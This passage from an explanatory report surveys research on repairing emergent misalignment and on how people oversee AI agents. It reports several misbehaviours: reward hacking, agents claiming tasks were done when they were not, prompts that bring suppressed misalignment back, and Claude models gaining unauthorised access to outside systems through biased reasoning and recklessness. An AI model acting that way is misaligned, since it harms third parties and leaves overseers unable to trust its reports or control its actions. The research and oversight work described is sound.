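The finding extends beyond OpenAI's model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Steering a single feature raised the misalignment rate of well-behaved models to as much as 62% and lowered that of misaligned models close to its original level. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

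Wang and colleagues also repaired the model without using the features. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its score for broad misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, but the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. An overseer who tested only for broad misalignment would have thought the two repairs almost equally good.

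### How to compute a direction and subtract it

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a simpler way to track and change a trait. The method needs only a description of the trait in words, such as "flatters the user". The model answers the same questions in ways that do and do not show the trait, and software records its internal activations, the numbers that make up its representations at a chosen layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the persona vector as the difference between the two groups' averages:

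v = average(with trait) − average(without trait)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average is (5, 3) for flattering answers and (1, 0) for candid ones. Then v = (4, 3), which has a length of 5. To steer away from flattery, engineers subtract a multiple c of this vector from the activation h whenever the model runs:

h′ = h − cv

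If h is (6, 5) and c is 0.5, the new activation is (4, 3.5). To measure how far an activation points in the direction of flattery, the engineers can multiply it by v, number by number, add the results and divide by the length of v. This gives (6 × 4 + 5 × 3)/5 = 7.8 before the change and 5.3 after it. They can also track this measurement during training to see whether a trait is growing before they read any answers.

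This example also shows how side effects arise. Suppose the second number helps the model recognise harmful requests. The engineers only wanted to reduce flattery, but the subtraction also reduced this number from 5 to 3.5. This would not happen if the directions for the two traits were at right angles, but the engineers cannot assume they are.

A model may still flatter people as much after the measurement falls, so researchers generate answers with and without steering and have another model score each one for the trait and for coherence. They should also test unrelated abilities. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted vectors for sycophancy and for hallucination, the tendency to make up facts, from three models. The strongest steering left each trait in fewer than 6% of answers. At least 89% of answers were coherent in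 five of the six combinations of model and trait, but steering a Llama model away from hallucination left only 40% coherent.

The direction can carry over from one model to another. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes computing a direction from a misaligned model and adding it to an aligned one without changing its weights. Subtracting the direction also leaves the weights unchanged, so whatever produces the trait is still in the model, and the trait may return if somebody turns the steering off.

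### Preventing a trait during training

Engineers can use preventative steering to keep a trait out of the weights. They add the trait's persona vector while the model is training and remove it afterwards. If the vector already makes the model flatter people, producing flattery requires less change to the weights. Once the vector is removed, the model should flatter people less than it would have after ordinary training.

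Tang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the trait in at least 89% of answers. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy fell to 27.9% in the Llama model but only to 76.4% in the largest Qwen model. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three models.

The researchers also measured how often harmful requests succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test. The figures compare ordinary fine-tuning with the strongest preventative steering:

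| Model | Steering against sycophancy | Steering against hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination changed how the models responded to harmful requests far more than it changed how much they hallucinated. The change was an improvement, though it may partly have come from undoing damage caused by fine-tuning on the hallucination data. Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects. In the largest Qwen model, the HarmBench result did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%.

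Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed all of this. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance. The large ones are still a good reason to use several safety tests after a repair, including tests of behaviour with no obvious connection to the defect.

### Defects that come back

Engineers can stop training from strengthening the features that cause an unwanted trait, instead of adding the trait during training. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) first identified 20 features in a Llama model that could both induce and repair emergent misalignment. They then added a term to the training objective that penalizes moving these features towards misalignment. For example, if a harmful feature has an activation of 2 in the original model and fine-tuning raises it to 5, the penalty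 is (5 − 2)² = 9. If the activation falls to 1, there is no penalty. A multiplier sets the weight of the penalty relative to learning the task.

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When the researchers kept the later layers of the network fixed, they could reduce misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence.

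Penalising the same 20 features also worked for models fine-tuned on other subjects. On average across six subjects, one setting cut misalignment by 93% and performance on the intended task by about 4%. The intended task was to give bad advice, because the researchers were testing whether they could stop a narrow behaviour from spreading while still letting the model learn it. Penalising random features worked less well, which is evidence that the chosen features were part of the cause.

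However, misalignment gradually returned as training continued, even with a strong penalty or with the later layers kept fixed. The researchers searched the same layer again and found other features that could produce the behaviour. When they blocked these as well, misalignment stayed lower. The original features were a real cause but not the only possible one. A pay system could fail in the same way. If the provider deletes length of service from the inputs, further training may lead the system to infer a career break from missing training courses.

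Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks a concept more completely. During training, it removes the part of each activation that lies in the directions representing the concept, so the model has to learn without that concept. In the two-number example, this would turn (6, 5) into (−0.24, 0.32), which measures zero in the direction of flattery. As with a penalty, this works only if the engineers have found the right directions and the unwanted behaviour can't arise through other directions.

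### Repairs that need no view of the inside

Developers can also use what they know about how training generalises, most obviously to filter the training data. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were incorrect. Filtering can therefore work even if it misses some bad examples, although someone still has to recognise enough of them.

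The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data, or 300 examples, was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A developer tracking the feature would have had a reason to inspect the data before any test answer looked wrong. But Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already studied the defect, and they acknowledge that an unknown defect would be harder to find.

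Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples in the training data but changes their context. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, putting the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before each example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Their explanation, similar to the one for preventative steering, is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

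The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues told each model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". This substantially reduced the misalignment caused by three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The instruction had to describe the unwanted trait. A similar instruction that mentioned code but not its errors did not help.

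Developers can choose a prompt without looking inside the model. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the more training with that prompt tends to suppress it. A developer can therefore compare prompts on a sample of answers before training. The method has also worked at larger scale, reducing emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the reinforcement learning of a production model, according to a study cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The misalignment came from reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded.

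Inoculation prompting fails when no prompt can bring out the trait. Riché and colleagues tried it on a model that refused to produce hate speech, one that followed instructions unreliably, and one that could not yet write in a particular cipher. It was among the least effective methods in these cases. CAFT did slightly better, and preventative steering worked in two of the three.

Their own method worked in all three. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to produce the unwanted trait, attached it during the main training and removed it afterward. The method requires examples of the trait but no understanding of how the model produces it.

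Across nine tasks, Riché and colleagues found that inoculation prompting and preventative steering both balanced suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one better than CAFT did. Their adapters did better still, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, by contrast, found that blocking features worked better than inoculation prompting and preventative steering. Each team ranked its own method first, and neither tested the other's, so it is too early to say whether the best repairs need knowledge of the model's internals.

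Knowledge of a system's internals helped most clearly when the data fit both the right rule and the wrong one, as with the professors and nurses, or when the outputs did not yet show a problem. It helped less with a known fault that developers could correct with a few hundred good examples. An employer that discovers its pay system is biased against career breaks will probably do better to ask for corrected training data than for a study of the network.

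### Suppressed but still there

A repair can pass its tests because the test prompts don't trigger the defect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that after common remedies for emergent misalignment, including inoculation prompting, a model can behave well in ordinary conversation but still behave badly when a prompt resembles something from its training.

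Riché and colleagues found that surprising cues could bring back misaligned behaviour after inoculation prompting. These included an instruction such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", a harmless remark about good and evil, and an instruction to play a role related to the training data. Tan and colleagues had noticed something similar in models they had fine-tuned on insecure code, which became broadly misaligned when told "You write insecure code".

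One explanation is that training taught the models to show the trait only when the inoculation prompt was present, so removing the prompt hides the trait and a similar prompt can restore it. Adapters should be less prone to this, because developers remove the adapter after training and users cannot recreate it by typing. In the researchers' tests, the basic version produced no new triggers of this kind. A version designed to preserve more of the wanted behaviour produced several, though they were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

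A large number of clean answers does little to rule out hidden triggers. In their standard test for misalignment, Riché and colleagues asked each model 48 questions ten times each, for 480 answers. If none was misaligned and all were independent, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 0.6%. But ten answers to the same question tend to be alike, and if they give no more information than one answer, the limit rises to about 6%. Both limits apply only to prompts like those in the test.

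Riché and colleagues therefore also searched for failures. An automated auditor held 20 conversations with each of several models. The researchers collected the 50 prompts that produced the most harm from each model, then tried them all on every model. On these prompts, the models trained with basic adapters were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that no triggers remained, since the auditor could have missed some.

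## What changes when the system is an agent that takes many actions?

A pay system makes one decision about each employee, so an overseer can count its outputs and compare them. An AI agent pursues a goal through a long series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages and running programs, usually without asking permission for each one. An overseer may not be able to approve so many actions, and the harm may come from their combined effect. She can instead set the agent's rules beforehand and revise them after seeing what it did. To do this well, she needs to know a good deal about how the agent generally works, and she still has to look at some of its runs.

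### Too many actions to approve, too late to review

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that manages email for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and forwards whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 and she needs a minute to check each one, she will spend 40 minutes of every hour checking, and the agent will save her little or no time.

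Reviewing overall patterns leaves the agent free to work, but Baum and colleagues consider this too coarse to prevent harms that build up over many small steps. Suppose that over a week the agent declines several meetings with students, each time reasonably, because the slot was already taken. Students tend to write at short notice, so they are refused most often, yet the head of the group regards supervising them as one of her main duties. In another version, the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents. It has a sensible reason each time, but the confidential work circulates far more widely than she would have allowed.

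A weekly review would reveal both problems. She could then offer the students new appointments, but six people would already have seen the manuscript, and she could not undo that.

### Setting the terms beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose adding anticipatory oversight, which Baum and Laux had already identified as a form of correction. Before the agent starts, the human writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. The head of the group might write that the agent should keep her mornings free for research, may not accept invitations abroad, should be generous to collaborators, and must ask her before replying to a lawyer. After the agent has worked within these terms, she inspects the record of its actions and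 its reasons for them, and revises the agenda for the next round.

She needs to revise it because nobody can list all their commitments in advance. She had never written down how much supervising students mattered to her, and she notices the omission only when she sees which requests the agent declined that week. Anticipatory oversight therefore protects the students no better than an ordinary weekly review in the first week, but it helps from the second week on. If she adds a rule that the agent must ask before declining more than two student requests in a week, it can decline at most two a week without her knowledge, however many students write.

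The proposal draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which describes what people do when they supervise a machine instead of operating a process themselves. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine the plan, monitors its work, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. Baum and colleagues place planning and teaching before the agent's run and learning after it. Monitoring and intervening happen during the run, when close supervision would defeat the purpose of using an agent and people's attention drifts anyway. Most of the supervisor's work therefore moves to before and after the run. The escalation conditions preserve some intervention during the run, at points she has chosen beforehand.

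Sheridan developed this account for physical systems, where it is usually clear whether the machine has done the right thing. A manager who delegates to a human assistant can ask whether he sees why something matters, and the assistant will have learned much of this from working in the profession. Baum and colleagues do not think we can rely on either advantage with an AI agent, so the human has to write out reasons that she could leave unspoken with a colleague.

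### What the human has to know about the agent

Anticipatory oversight reduces the need to follow each action, but it depends heavily on general knowledge. The head of the group has to know what the agent can do. If she doesn't realise that it can attach files, she won't think to forbid it from sending manuscripts. She also has to know how it responds to instructions. Baum and colleagues require the agent to track the agenda, which means that its behaviour would change if the agenda did. She could test this by giving it the same 50 old messages with and without the rule about students. If the rule should have changed some of the answers but the agent declines the same requests both times, the rule is having no effect.

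An instruction to ask when in doubt is useful only if the agent tends to be in doubt when it is likely to make a mistake. She can check this by comparing the cases it referred to her with a sample of those it didn't. She also needs logs from the email system as well as the agent's own account, which may be inaccurate. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported completing a task when the state of the computer system showed that they had not.

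Some limits require much less knowledge of the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that a written instruction not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. An agent that only summarises email should have permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. An overseer can confirm this from the settings, without understanding how the model works or reading its summaries. But permissions are coarse, so an agent that must send email needs some other limit on what it sends.

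Baum and colleagues describe four ways in which their arrangement can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the example | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It does not mention students | The user |
| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | The new rule about students never reaches the agent | The provider |
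| Compliance | The agent does not keep to the agenda as it works | It has the rule but declines a third student without asking | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The user files the weekly record unread | The user, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

Any of the first three failures could make the agent refuse too many students, and each needs a different repair. The user can find a specification failure by rereading her agenda. To tell a translation failure from a compliance failure, someone has to find out what instructions the agent had when it declined a particular student. The same limit applied in the Horizon and Claude cases, where a description of the intended design could not show what the software had actually done.

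One objection is that these measures may produce only an illusion of control, because an organisation could write agendas and schedule inspections to satisfy a regulator while the agent carries on as before. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach does not prevent this, but say it makes the illusion easier to recognise. They argue that an agenda containing real reasons can be distinguished from a checklist, that a proper inspection compares the whole course of the agent's actions with those reasons, and that the user must answer for harm within her role even if she followed every procedure and was not at fault. A more direct test of control would be to change the agenda and see whether the agent behaves differently.

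The arrangement also takes time and attention, and Baum and colleagues expect it to fail if the user has no support. Their account is philosophical, and they have not tested it on people using agents. They think current systems probably don't meet its technical requirements, which include records that a person can realistically read and revisions that take effect promptly. They conclude that organisations should put off using high-risk agents until systems meet these requirements.

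### What developers check and what they skip

Software developers already supervise agents, and some of their habits resemble this proposal. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

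Many of the developers said they began by giving the agent standing instructions or listing things it must never delete, though some just accepted the default settings. They then planned the task with the agent and divided it into small pieces that they could test separately. They reviewed the code afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent as it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning. One developer found that if the agent went off course, it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again than to redirect it.

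The developers reviewed code more or less carefully depending on its purpose. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code themselves, and whenever the agent fixed one thing, they felt they had to check everything again.

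Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to keep reviewing manageable. Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's changes and explanations for signs of trouble. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

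Each shortcut replaces some checking of the output with a general belief about the agent. The belief that the agent follows its plan is wrong whenever it departs from the plan, and those are the cases the developer needs to know about. Tests provide better evidence because they run the code and check the results, but they reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. One developer suggested that people could ignore the code completely if they took full responsibility for the tests. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is the riskiest of the four shortcuts, because the developer is least likely to recognise a mistake there.

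The interviews record what developers say they do, but they don't measure how many errors developers miss. The participants were experienced and worked at well-resourced firms, and the researchers expect others to find oversight harder. These developers gave their agents small tasks, so they could skip watching the agents work without losing much. The study is weaker evidence about an agent that works alone for many hours.

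### Does Article 14 fit agents?

The AI Act predates the widespread use of agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) depend on two assumptions: that an overseer can understand the system's behaviour in real time, and that its actions can technically be halted or reversed. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated the events that should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist.

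This is a problem for Wojdyło's reading of the power to stop a system. Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 employees and the overseer stops it after 600. She may have been right to stop it, but she can't leave things in a safe state unless she knows which 600 it has paid. The point about anticipating events also applies to Baum and colleagues' escalation conditions, which the user must think of beforehand.

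Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that overseers will have the general knowledge they need. The company that builds an agent often uses another company's model, and the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough detail for close oversight. They read deployers' duties more narrowly than Wojdyło does. In their view, a deployer must assign competent people and monitor the system, but the Act does not clearly require the deployer to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies.

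Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it would probably not cover the agent that manages a researcher's correspondence, but it would cover one that screens job applicants. Baum and colleagues believe anticipatory oversight could satisfy Article 14 in such cases, because a readable record would help the overseer monitor the agent and the escalation conditions would help her intervene. By contrast, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes sending every action to a human reviewer as meeting the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose".

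By contrast, Nannini and colleagues propose setting the level of oversight separately for each action, just before the agent takes it. Software would estimate the risk from the type of action and the circumstances at that moment. A credit application that scored close to the approval threshold, for example, would need closer oversight than a clear case because the system would be more likely to decide it wrongly. Lower-risk actions could be audited later, but that would not be enough for payments, emails to outsiders or changes to a live database if their irreversible effects left an unacceptable risk. While one action waited for approval, the agent could continue with any steps that did not depend on it. Nannini and colleagues say no existing software meets this requirement.

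If the researcher's agent takes 320 actions a day and 5% are risky, she would have to approve only 16. The system could stop the manuscript before it was first sent out. But it would probably allow every refusal to a student, because each one carries little risk by itself. To catch the refusals, the system would have to take earlier ones into account, or she would have to notice the pattern when she inspected the record. The two proposals therefore work best together, and both need someone who knows the agent and its work well enough to say which actions are risky.

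### From particular runs to a general tendency

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows that reading particular runs can reveal something general about how models behave. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error gave them one.

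Anthropic used software to find the runs that people should read. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the incidents. A later search covered about 481 million, which a person reading one a minute would need more than 900 years to get through. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as serious.

Researchers then studied the first three incidents by reading the models' actions and stated reasoning. They also re-ran the models from chosen points, changing some of the evidence to see whether the models would act differently. They found two tendencies, to different degrees in different models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

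The models' stated reasoning was useful but not conclusive evidence. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation, but it later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Anthropic also notes that visible reasoning can leave out part of what a model is thinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines the possibility that incidents will get harder to investigate as AI becomes more capable.

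Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies before the incidents, but it had not learned from its pre-release tests that they could become this serious. General knowledge of the models was therefore not enough to predict what happened. Once researchers had read the runs, they could test for the tendencies and try to reduce them without examining every later output. They scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated situations from 1 (best) to 10. They then took a partly trained version of one model, which averaged about 5.2, and trained it with more exercises in respecting limits. The resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

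The improvement came even though Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It appeared in simulations, and Anthropic is cautious about how well such results predict real-world behaviour.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation would have protected the affected organisations whatever the models' tendencies. The additional training could not help those organisations, but it may reduce the harm the next time a barrier fails.
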